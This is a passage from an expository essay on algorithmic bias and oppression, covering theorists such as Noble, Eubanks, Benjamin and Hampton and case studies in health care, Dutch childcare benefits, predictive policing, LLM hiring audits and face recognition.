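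Her searches therefore show a serious representational harm, in which a system demeans a group. Later audits support her account of advertising better than her account of ranking. Her wider conclusion, that automated systems in general reinforce oppression, needs evidence from outside search.

### Eubanks and Benjamin

In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks argues that the software American public agencies use to decide who gets benefits, housing or a visit from child-protection workers has created a "digital poorhouse". In the nineteenth century, counties sent poor people to poorhouses, which supervised them and discouraged them from asking for help. Eubanks thinks databases and risk scores now do much the same, out of sight of the middle class. Officials often adopt these tools to save money or share scarce help fairly. But the tools make it easier to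 treat poverty as an individual failing to be monitored, and they let the public avoid deciding whether to provide enough for everyone. Her account centres on class, whereas Noble's is mostly about race and gender.

The sociologist Ruha Benjamin called her version of the idea the "New Jim Code" in her 2019 book *Race After Technology*, after the Jim Crow laws that enforced racial segregation in the American South. Benjamin argues that new technologies can reproduce racial hierarchy while people regard them as more objective than the openly racist systems of the past. People would protest if an official rejected applicants for being Black, but they may accept a score that leads to similar rejections because it looks like a neutral calculation. Benjamin writes that the intention to deepen inequality was more explicit in an earlier era, whereas designers now perpetuate it because they "are not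 thinking carefully about systemic racism". She argues that well-meant technical fixes can also perpetuate it.

### A definition, and two neighbouring ideas

Noble, Eubanks and Benjamin mostly explain algorithmic oppression through cases. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) defines it, building on Elanor Taylor's account of oppression. Under this definition, algorithmic oppression occurs when "automated, data-driven and predictive systems" add to an unjust arrangement that holds one social group down and favours another. A network of laws, norms, stereotypes and institutional rules already maintains that arrangement. The paper's examples include hate-speech filters that label Black and queer ways of speaking as toxic, and airport scanners that repeatedly flag transgender travellers. Two of its three authors worked at DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, so the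 idea had reached the industry that Noble was criticizing.

They set it beside two other wrongs, and trace all three to patterns of power that outlived colonial rule:

- Algorithmic exploitation occurs when the institutions and industries around algorithms take unfair advantage of people for their own benefit. Companies pay very low rates to the people who label training data, for instance, some of them prisoners. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its tools on elections in Nigeria and Kenya, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain.
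- Algorithmic dispossession occurs when rules for the digital economy concentrate power, assets or rights in the hands of a few. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of the 2019 G20 summit, where India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows because they felt it ignored their interests.

A worker who labels images for very low pay may never be scored by the model she helps train, so a test of the model's decisions would miss how she is treated. The categories can also overlap. Mohamed and colleagues use New Zealand's predictive tools for child welfare, which affected Māori families, to illustrate both oppression and exploitation. They warn that their approach can reduce people's lives to crude pairs such as "powerful and oppressed", and recommend combining it with other kinds of history and criticism.

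### Bias, discrimination, injustice and oppression

These words are easy to run together, and four invented cases help to separate them.

A tablet that reads right-handed people's handwriting slightly better than left-handed people's shows algorithmic bias, because it works differently for two groups. This is not discrimination in the legal sense, since handedness is not a protected characteristic, and left-handed users lose only a few seconds correcting words.

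If a theatre's casting software screens out men who apply to play Juliet's mother, it discriminates by sex. But most people would accept the director's reason, so the discrimination is not unjust.

If a restaurant owner dislikes male waiters and sets the hiring software to reject them, the rejections are discriminatory and unjust. They are not oppression, because the rejected men can work at the restaurant next door and do not face connected barriers as men in the rest of their lives.

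Suppose every large landlord in a city buys the same screening program, which rejects people for old eviction filings. Landlords there have long been quicker to file for eviction against Black tenants than against others, and people who can't rent near good jobs fall further behind. The program extends an existing system of barriers and is hard to escape, so it is a case of algorithmic oppression.

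The four categories are not neatly nested. Noble's search results for "black girls" fit the definition of algorithmic oppression fairly well, but employment law would not treat them as discrimination because they did not involve a job application. A lawyer and a follower of Noble could therefore disagree about whether the results warranted investigation.

### Hampton's case against the usual vocabulary

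In *Black Feminist Musings on Algorithmic Oppression* (2021), Lelia Marie Hampton, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the most direct case for changing the field's vocabulary. The paper was addressed to the main academic conference on fairness in computing and has a deliberately angry tone. Hampton extends Noble's concept from women and people of colour to everyone who is oppressed, including disabled, poor and transgender people, and argues that the field's polite terms are part of the problem.

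Hampton first criticizes the word "bias" for making harm sound like an accident or a side effect of well-meant work. Hampton thinks the word also removes responsibility, hides the social structures behind a system's results, and understates what those results do to people. If police software keeps sending patrols to the same Black neighbourhood, calling this "bias" suggests that somebody should adjust the software, while calling it "oppression" also leads people to question what the patrols are for.

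Hampton also objects to the legal phrase "protected groups", asking who protects these groups and from whom, since the police certainly don't. Hampton thinks the phrase is well-intentioned but doesn't change anybody's circumstances, and that "oppressed" would be more accurate. A lawyer could answer that "protected" means only that the law forbids certain treatment. That is a fair defence of the term in court but a weaker one in a research paper, because the legal term doesn't single out the groups Hampton is worried about.

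Hampton follows Benjamin in arguing that hiring more diverse engineers is an inadequate remedy. The idea is popular, and these engineers might notice problems that others miss, but one Black engineer on a team may have no influence, and a few hundred Black employees among tens of thousands cannot redirect a company that puts profit first. The policy can also shift the burden of repairing products from the company to the new recruits, who are expected to do this work while coping with racism at work. As evidence, Hampton cites Google's ousting of Timnit Gebru, a well-known researcher on AI ethics, and April Christina Curley, despite their advocacy for equity.

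Hampton claims only that diversity won't necessarily solve the problem, and two departures could not prove the stronger claim that it never helps. Hampton praises five Ugandan women who designed a kit that estimates the likelihood of a common vaginal infection and directs users to the nearest clinic. Hampton also wants funders to let marginalized scientists pursue their own research. Control over the work is what matters on this view, and a company can hire many marginalized scientists without giving them any.

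Finally, Hampton argues that some systems should not exist in any form, including predictive policing, autonomous weapons and scores that judges use to predict reoffending. Researchers who debate which fairness formula such a score should satisfy have already accepted that there should be a score. Publishing a system's code would not help much either. If immigration officers used open-source face recognition to find parents and separate them from their children, the parents would gain nothing from being able to read the code. Hampton objects to particular uses of the technology, and allows that a neural network by itself is probably not evil.

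However, Hampton's proposed rule for deciding which uses to allow is much too strict. It would forbid any technology that benefits the majority but harms a few people who are probably oppressed. Taken literally, it would have banned the pulse oximeter, which has missed low oxygen more often in Black patients but has also helped doctors detect it in many patients of every colour. The better response was to demand an oximeter that works on dark skin. Hampton's argument is more convincing for systems meant to punish or kill, where greater accuracy may only make the harm more efficient.

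### The argument and its weak points

Put in order, the case that Noble, Hampton and their allies make for the concept runs roughly like this:

1. The failures of automated systems follow existing social hierarchies.
2. Institutions produce these failures through their normal work, so they are not a matter of chance.
3. The word "bias" hides this.
4. Research that aims only at bias therefore aims at the wrong thing.

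The first premise is a claim about a pattern, and striking cases are weak evidence for one. People who look for failures that hurt marginalized groups will find some, and may not write about failures that hurt everyone or the privileged. The concept may also be too broad for any evidence to count against it. The philosopher Susan Castro, in the Blog of the APA's *Engendering Algorithmic Oppressions*, describes oppression as unjust treatment or control that is prolonged, works at scale on classes of people, and cannot be escaped. Castro adds that algorithms by their nature tend to meet these criteria. If so, "oppression" could cover almost every unfair program that enough people have to use. Hampton goes further and traces any tool that perpetuates violence to a single system of white supremacy, capitalism and patriarchy. Hampton also counts both failing to recognize Black faces and recognizing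 them for the police as oppressive, so it is hard to see what a face-recognition company could do that would count as evidence against oppression.

The best reply is that even if the general idea may be too loose to refute, researchers can test and refute narrower claims that a given system harms a given group in a given way. For example, a soap dispenser that ignores only light skin does not meet Liao and Huebner's conditions for congruence. *Invisible in Search?* (2025), an audit of how Google's image results depict victims of the Holocaust, found women less visible than men, contrary to its starting assumption. Castro's own view leaves room for such results, since it allows that algorithms might correct human prejudice and relieve some forms of oppression.

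Critics of the second premise point to ordinary technical causes. In 2020 people noticed that a system for sharpening blurred portraits had given Barack Obama a white face. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, explained that machine learning "systems are biased when data is biased". Hundreds of people then argued about this on Twitter. Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, reports that some supported LeCun's explanation, while others accused him of ignoring scholars who had shown that the problem went beyond data.

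LeCun's explanation is compatible with the second premise, because skewed data can be the immediate cause of an error while a history of unequal power can explain why the data are skewed and why nobody checked. Kodak's film, for example, had both a chemical and a commercial explanation. Still, the technical cause matters to anyone who wants to stop the harm soon. Google removed pornography from the first page for "Black girls" without first ending racism, which counts against Hampton's claim that nobody can abolish algorithmic oppression without abolishing all oppression. Castro replies that such updates make no real progress, because Google may fix the results for one phrase but not for "Chinese girls", or another search engine may make the same mistake. The Keyword Planner episode supports Castro. But "no real progress" is too harsh, because a Black girl who searches for "Black girls" and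 finds a coding club is better off, even if the next product repeats the error.

Intention causes a different problem for the second premise. Hampton says that oppression confines people in a way that is "intentional, chronic, and inescapable", and treats biased results as an intentional by-product of oppressive institutions. Neither Young's account nor Castro's list requires intention. If algorithmic oppression had to be intentional, Noble's search results might not qualify, since she offers no evidence that anyone at Google wanted them. Hampton's paper suggests a solution. It distinguishes systems that people claim to have built inadvertently from those built as weapons against marginalized people, and says that intention matters less than what happens to those affected. It would be clearer to drop intention from the definition and use it to assign blame. A company would then have a duty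 to fix a harm even if it hadn't foreseen it, and would also deserve blame if it knew about the harm and carried on.

Whether the word "bias" obscures the role of institutions depends on who is using it. Friedman and Nissenbaum define preexisting bias as coming from social institutions, so a careful writer can say everything Noble says without mentioning oppression. Zajko answers that most technical work leaves out that part of the meaning. Researchers may try to correct for "societal bias", but they usually treat its origins as irrelevant or as somebody else's job. Claims about biased data can also help a company deflect responsibility by placing the fault outside its product. Zajko considers reducing bias quite different from reducing oppression.

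The word "oppression" also has drawbacks. Hampton quotes Frye's remark that the word "repels", and notes that three years after Noble's book most people in the field still preferred "algorithmic bias". An engineer who could fix a product next week may stop reading when told that white researchers are complicit in violence until they take up radical theory. Hampton answers that softer language spares the feelings of people who benefit from the system, to the detriment of those it hurts. Both sides are guessing about how readers react. An experiment could test this by giving engineers the same findings under each label and recording what they do next. The term has not repelled everyone. Mohamed and colleagues used it while at DeepMind, and Carey and Wu have since adopted it in writing for fairness researchers.

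Researchers who only close a gap in error rates, without asking what the system is for, can leave the main harm untouched, as Hampton's examples from policing show. That isn't a reason to stop measuring gaps, because without counts nobody could check whether a system's failures follow a hierarchy. Noble, for example, counted how many of ten search results were pornographic, and Urman and Makhortykh counted advertisements.

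## Harms in health care, welfare, hiring and policing

A single search engine is a narrower test of Noble's claim than software that helps decide who gets care from a nurse, a welfare benefit, a job interview or a visit from the police.

### Five kinds of harm

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 papers and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and sorted the harms they describe into five themes:

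- Allocative harm is the loss of a good or an opportunity, such as a job, a home or medical care, through a system's decision.
- Representational harm, the kind that Noble found, includes stereotyping or erasing a group as well as demeaning it.
- Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for one group than for another. People may have to change how they talk before a voice assistant understands them.
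- Interpersonal harm damages people's relationships, privacy or control over their lives. One woman who had left a controlling boyfriend found that a second person was connected to her car through its app.
- Societal harm builds up across institutions, as when misinformation spreads or data centres use up water.

One system can cause several of these types of harm at once, and about 80% of the papers described more than one. The themes reflect what researchers chose to write about, so they can't be used to work out which harm is most common. Shelby and colleagues count a loss as allocative harm only if it falls on a historically marginalized group. A definition that covers anyone's loss is more useful for testing the idea of algorithmic oppression, because under the narrower one a hiring model that turned away white applicants could never count as evidence against that idea.

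Allocative harm is the easiest of the five to check, because a person either got the job, benefit or care or didn't. It can arise when a model predicts the wrong quantity, treats group membership as a warning sign, learns from records that its own decisions helped to create, or judges applicants in similar ways for many employers.

### A health-care score that predicted spending

The best evidence about a wrong proxy label comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 study by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues. They studied the American tool that Carey and Wu use to open their survey. The researchers had the tool's inputs, target and scores together with the patients' medical records, which outside researchers rarely get. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Optum developed the tool.

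The study followed 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with the top 3% of risk scores for its extra-care programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile for it. The tool that produced the scores used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical spending in the next year.

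The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of spending had to understate how ill Black patients were.

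The study's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation, not a working model. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. When they trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% if the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% if it predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. Changing the label thus nearly doubled the Black share, a large effect but smaller than the simulated one.

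Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with Obermeyer's team on a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to put an improved version into a later release. But they measured this reduction on stored data, so it doesn't establish that hospitals switched to the new version or that more Black patients got a nurse.

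The choice of label was a plain error, in that nobody seems to have wanted the result and a better label was available. It also produced algorithmic bias on any definition. Whether the case amounts to oppression depends on why Black patients cost less. The records suggest that they faced barriers to care rather than receiving equally good care more cheaply, because at the same score they had more severe diabetes and high blood pressure, and more of their spending went on emergency visits and dialysis. All of them had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles, such as transport, work and child care, and to distrust and doctors' prejudice. Because these patients had received less care in the past, the tool directed less care to them in the future. It meets Liao and Huebner's conditions for congruence much more clearly than the soap dispenser does.

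### Nationality as a warning sign in the Netherlands

Unlike the American tool, which left race out, a Dutch one used nationality directly. The Dutch tax authority pays parents much of the cost of childcare in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model trained on past applications to select new ones for officials to review by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), applicants without Dutch citizenship got higher risk scores. The newspaper *Trouw* reported in the same year that a low income also made selection more likely. The officials reviewing these applications could see that the score was high but weren't shown the reasons.

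After a review, officials could demand the whole year's benefit back if parents could not document a small part of their own contribution, and some families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. Officials also refused payment plans to parents they judged to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but by 2025 the government had recognized roughly 40,000 as victims.

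In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later imposed a fine of €2.75 million. *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, blamed ministers, parliament, officials and the administrative courts for violating basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the next month. *Blind to People and the Law* (2024), the report of a second parliamentary inquiry, warned that the same thing could happen again.

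It is unclear how much of the damage the model caused, though people often call this an algorithm scandal. A team of human investigators targeted whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to their clients, without needing a risk score for each parent. The demand for full repayment came from a harsh reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019. Even a model that treated all groups fairly would have sent parents into that system. Isolating the model's effect would require knowing how often it flagged Dutch and foreign parents with the same faults in their paperwork, and how many of the ruined families it had selected.

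Even without those figures, this is the clearest case of oppression among the four. A foreign parent with a low income was more likely to face a review, then a debt far out of proportion to the mistake, then a refusal to let her pay in instalments, and finally a court that sided with the officials. Each barrier made the next one harder to escape, as in Frye's birdcage. "Bias" accurately describes the use of nationality as a feature, but it leaves out most of what happened to the families. Some of the individual decisions could be called errors, but that word hardly fits a practice that continued for years while parents complained.

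### Feedback in predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. Those records depend partly on where officers looked. Obermeyer and colleagues note in passing that policing algorithms predict measured crime, which also reflects heavier scrutiny of some groups.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police hold 60 past records for district A and 40 for district B. Each day one patrol goes to the district with more records, finds one crime and adds one record. The patrol goes to A every day, because A always has more records. After 100 days A has 160 records and B still has 40, so A appears to have four times as much crime as B.

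The result depends on the rule for sending the patrol and on who else reports crime:

| Rule | Records in A after 100 days | Records in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patrol always goes where records are higher | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| The patrol visits each district in proportion to its records (average result) | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| The patrol goes where records are higher, and residents of each district also report one crime a day | 260 | 140 | 65% |

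Splitting the patrols in proportion stops the gap from growing, on average, but never corrects it. Residents' reports reduce the problem. In all three versions, no one could tell from the records that the districts are the same.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues showed mathematically that software which learns from crimes that patrols discover can keep sending officers back to the same places regardless of the true crime rates. They propose giving a discovered crime less weight the more likely the police were to be there anyway. They also found that including residents' crime reports reduces this feedback but doesn't remove it.

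In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac ran a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, a widely used commercial predictive policing product, on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. A national health survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the police records were concentrated in poorer neighbourhoods with mostly non-white residents. The algorithm would have sent officers back to those neighbourhoods and targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people.

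This was a simulation, and PredPol's defenders objected that the company did not use its software to predict drug crimes. It focused on crimes that victims usually report, such as burglary and car theft, for which the feedback should be weaker. Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018) also reported evidence from a randomized trial in Los Angeles, in which officers followed the algorithm's map on some days and a human analyst's map on others. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol, which is a reason for caution, though random assignment makes the comparison hard to dismiss. A greater limitation is that the analysts used police records too. The trial suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts, but it does not show whether both were sending officers to the wrong places.

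Victims' reports are also a biased measure of crime. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated crime in Bogotá and found that if people in some districts report a smaller share of crimes, the software can send too few patrols there and too many elsewhere. The predictions can also be inaccurate. In 2023, The Markup checked 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 1 in 200 matched a crime that was later reported.

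In the invented example, the software makes an error, and district A may have started with more records by chance. It would be a case of oppression if district A had more records because the police had long watched a marginalized group more closely, and if the extra patrols led to searches and arrests that made it harder for residents to find work. Crime victim surveys would help to distinguish the two cases, because they don't depend on patrols or on people's willingness to call the police. A city could compare the surveys with its police records in each district, before and after it bought the software. It should make the same comparison for patrols that officers plan by hand, since habit can produce the same feedback loop.

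### Language models that rank job applicants

Employers have begun to use large language models to sort job applications. Researchers audit these models with a method that economists developed to test human employers. The method is to submit pairs of identical résumés under names that suggest different races or sexes, and compare how often each group gets a reply. In a field experiment that sent about 83,000 applications to large American companies, distinctively Black names lowered the reply rate by 2.1 percentage points.

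In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models the same kind of test, with 24,024 pairs for each. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names by 2.12 points. Every later model either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only one to favour men, while ten of the other twelve models tested for gender favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training pushed the models past neutrality and then, in some cases, back towards it. That is plausible, but the evidence for the earlier bias comes from a single model.

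Other audits found different patterns. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. All five estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. Part of that gap came from wording, because the researchers had described the men with adjectives such as "decisive" and the women with adjectives such as "empathetic". With identical wording, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire women but recommended lower pay for them.

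The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how models score candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that assertive wording lowered six models' scores for women, and coded exclusionary language lowered them for non-white candidates. The main cause was an explicit label stating the candidate's demographic group, which a real résumé seldom contains.

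Some of the disagreement may come from how the audits are done. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five current models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, varying only the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a gap that remained significant after statistical correction. The advantage of being listed first was about as large as any demographic difference they measured. When the models saw the same application under four names, they rated the candidates equally every time, and when asked about the purpose of the request, they nearly always identified it as a fairness test. The usual side-by-side audit may therefore reveal very little about how a model treats applicants who actually differ.

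These results count against a simple version of the claim that automated systems follow existing hierarchies. Current language models show no consistent bias against Black applicants or women when résumés are matched. But matching résumés also removes much of what the theory of oppression is about. If segregation and poor schools give Black applicants weaker résumés on average, a model that ignores names will still reject more of them, and an audit using matched résumés will not detect the disparity.

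### Rejection by every employer at once

Real applications are better evidence, though the best data predate current language models. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses four million applications made between 2018 and 2022 through pymetrics, a company that scored people on how they played online games. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the employer's current staff from random players. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which comfortably passes the four-fifths rule.

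The results behind that average varied widely between jobs. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, as the federal guidelines require, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and 25.9% of Black applicants' applications went to such positions. Only 0.5% of positions had an adverse impact on white applicants. These disparities occurred even though the games include no names or addresses and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. The pattern only partly follows American racial hierarchy, since Asian applicants faced adverse impact in 5.3% of positions and Hispanic applicants in 0.8%. Many applicants lived outside the United States, and only about 40% stated their race.

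Because many employers used the same supplier, the study could also follow people from one application to the next. Among those who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than chance would predict. To check whether these people had simply applied for the wrong jobs, Bommasani and colleagues ran every applicant through every model, and found that each would have received at least one recommendation. But to bring the risk of being rejected for every position below 0.1%, applicants would have needed to send 25 applications, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

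Some applicants may be rejected by every employer even when employers buy from different suppliers. In a simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants, and about 20% of the applicants were rejected by every firm. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, so these rejections were not necessarily all unjust. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) discusses when such exclusion wrongs people. One argument is that excluded applicants could reasonably reject the system if a cheap alternative would shut out fewer people, but not if it would only shut out different people.

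In these data, rejection by every employer most resembles Frye's cage, but people who play a game badly are an aggregate, not a social group. On present evidence, the racial gaps are bias and may be part of oppression. To settle the matter, researchers would need to know whether the games predict good work, whether the same groups also face barriers elsewhere in the job market, and whether rejected applicants stay unemployed longer. If the games don't predict good work, the rejections are also errors, whatever the applicant's race.

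### Mobley v. Workday and the retreat from disparate impact

Mobley v. Workday is the main American court test of these questions. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says that screening software from Workday, which supplies many large employers, kept him out of more than 100 jobs before an employer had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). In 2024 the judge accepted that a software supplier could be liable as an agent of the employers who use its software. The next year she let applicants aged 40 and over pursue their age claims together.

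In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the latest claims against Workday, which Gao and colleagues describe as class-action claims that its software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Workday had also argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, the judge called this argument "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries.

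These rulings do not establish whether the software discriminates. One man's hundred rejections could result from bias, an error in how the software read his applications, or a crowded job market. It would be more useful to compare how often Workday's software recommends similarly qualified applicants for the same job by race, age and disability, but the lawsuit may be the only way to get that data.

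The federal government has largely stopped bringing cases of this kind. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact the lowest possible priority, and the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that relied on it by the end of September. The Justice Department dropped disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money in December 2025. The Transportation Department did the same in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department did so in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

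The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion against the EEOC guidelines would limit disparate impact to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, according to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026). Employers would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap and that outside factors did not. Any alternative they proposed would have to serve the employer equally well.

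Like the Federal Trade Commission, the department argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers to decide by race. The concern has some basis, since several models in Gao and colleagues' audit favoured Black names on identical résumés. But Hill (2026) reports in *DOJ Deems EEOC Protection Against Worker Discrimination Is Unconstitutional* that civil rights advocates fear the opinion will make discrimination harder to prove, and the opinion's requirement about causes supports that fear. An employer that screened by commuting distance could argue that residential segregation, not its software, caused the gap. Nearly everything that Noble and her allies call algorithmic oppression works through such outside factors. The opinion guides federal agencies, however, and doesn't bind the judge in Mobley's case.

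## Harms in face recognition, speech and language

Software that processes faces, voices and writing can work worse for one group than for another, which is a quality-of-service harm, or describe a group in demeaning ways, which is a representational harm. Hiring software harms people mostly by rejecting them, whereas software of this kind often makes no such decision. People can still lose a job or their liberty when an employer or a police force acts on the software's output.

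### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that labelled faces as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Researchers usually tested such programs on collections of mostly light-skinned faces (80% in one, 86% in another), so a program could score well overall and still fail on dark skin. Buolamwini and Gebru instead collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist placed each face on a six-point scale of skin types, and the three darkest types counted as "darker".

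The programs mislabelled these shares of each group:

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The errors for darker women are barely visible in the overall figures. Comparing results only by skin type or only by gender would also have understated them, and Face++ did best on darker men.

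Poor photographs were one possible explanation for the errors, since some African portraits were of lower quality than the European ones. But South Africa's portraits were good and included people of every skin type, and Microsoft's program still made all its mistakes there on darker women. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might be associated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. Muthukumar later concluded that skin type has a minimal effect on such programs, according to *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020). If so, something other than skin colour caused the errors, but the programs were still least accurate for darker women.

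The companies learned of the results in December 2017 and had all released new versions by the following August, when a follow-up audit tested them on the same portraits, which none of the companies had received. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon and a smaller firm, Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, did much worse than Microsoft and Face++, mislabelling 31% and 23% of darker women respectively. The speed of the repairs suggests that the gap had lasted because the companies had not looked for it or had little reason to close it.

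### From labelling faces to recognizing them

Gender Shades tested programs that classify gender, not programs that identify people, though people often cite it as evidence that face recognition misidentifies Black people. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) treats the two tasks as separate lines of research. A face recognition system compares two photographs and gives them a similarity score. It reports a match if the score is above a threshold that the system's owner chooses. The system can miss a true match or report a false one, and raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses.

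The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, tests these systems for both misses and false matches. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, misses depend heavily on the photograph, such as whether a dark face is underexposed. False matches differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, because some algorithms give higher similarity scores to different people from the same group. This can happen when the training data include too few people from that group.

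Average accuracy is now extremely high. In *Face Recognition*, a June 2026 talk, Patrick Grother (2026), who works on NIST's tests, said that a leading recent algorithm will always find the right person if that person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old and the new one is reasonably good. He listed demographic differences among the exceptions. Using the same threshold for everyone, one algorithm falsely matched different men aged 20 to 35 about once in 24,000 comparisons when both were born in Poland, compared with about once in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana and once in 1,600 when both were born in Vietnam.

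Even small error rates add up in a search, which makes many comparisons. At these rates, if a system compared a man's photograph separately with those of 10,000 other men of the same age and origin, it would return an average of 0.4 false matches for Poland and 6.5 for Ghana. Real searches generally use stricter thresholds, and some don't work as a series of separate comparisons, so the example shows only how a small difference in rates grows with the number of comparisons.

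In NIST's 2019 tests, the most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate, so the differences are not necessary for accuracy. Buolamwini and Gebru cite earlier research in which Western systems did better on Western faces and Asian systems on Asian faces, so the differences don't simply follow American racial hierarchy either. That pattern suggests the training data is a cause, although wealth and power also affect who can afford to build these systems and whose faces they collect.

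### The threshold that British police use

British police use face recognition software to search about 19 million custody photographs around 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). They do this to identify unknown people in images from security cameras, phones and doorbells. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software, made by Cognitec, with pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs.

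When the volunteer was in the database and the laboratory set no threshold, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. That is the average accuracy, and it was nearly the same for every group. A strict threshold of 0.90 opened a gap, because the software then found the right person for 98% of Asian, 91% of white and 87% of Black volunteers. The largest differences appeared at lower thresholds when the volunteer was not in the database, so that any match was false. The table shows how often the software found the right person across all groups, and how often it returned a wrong one for each group of volunteers:

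| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong person: white | Wrong person: Asian | Wrong person: Black men | Wrong person: Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

A false match endangers someone in the database, not the person in the searched image. The person wrongly matched becomes a possible suspect and usually belongs to the same group as the person in the image.

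Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Their national council raised the threshold for a possible match far enough to reduce the bias significantly, but reversed the decision a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%.

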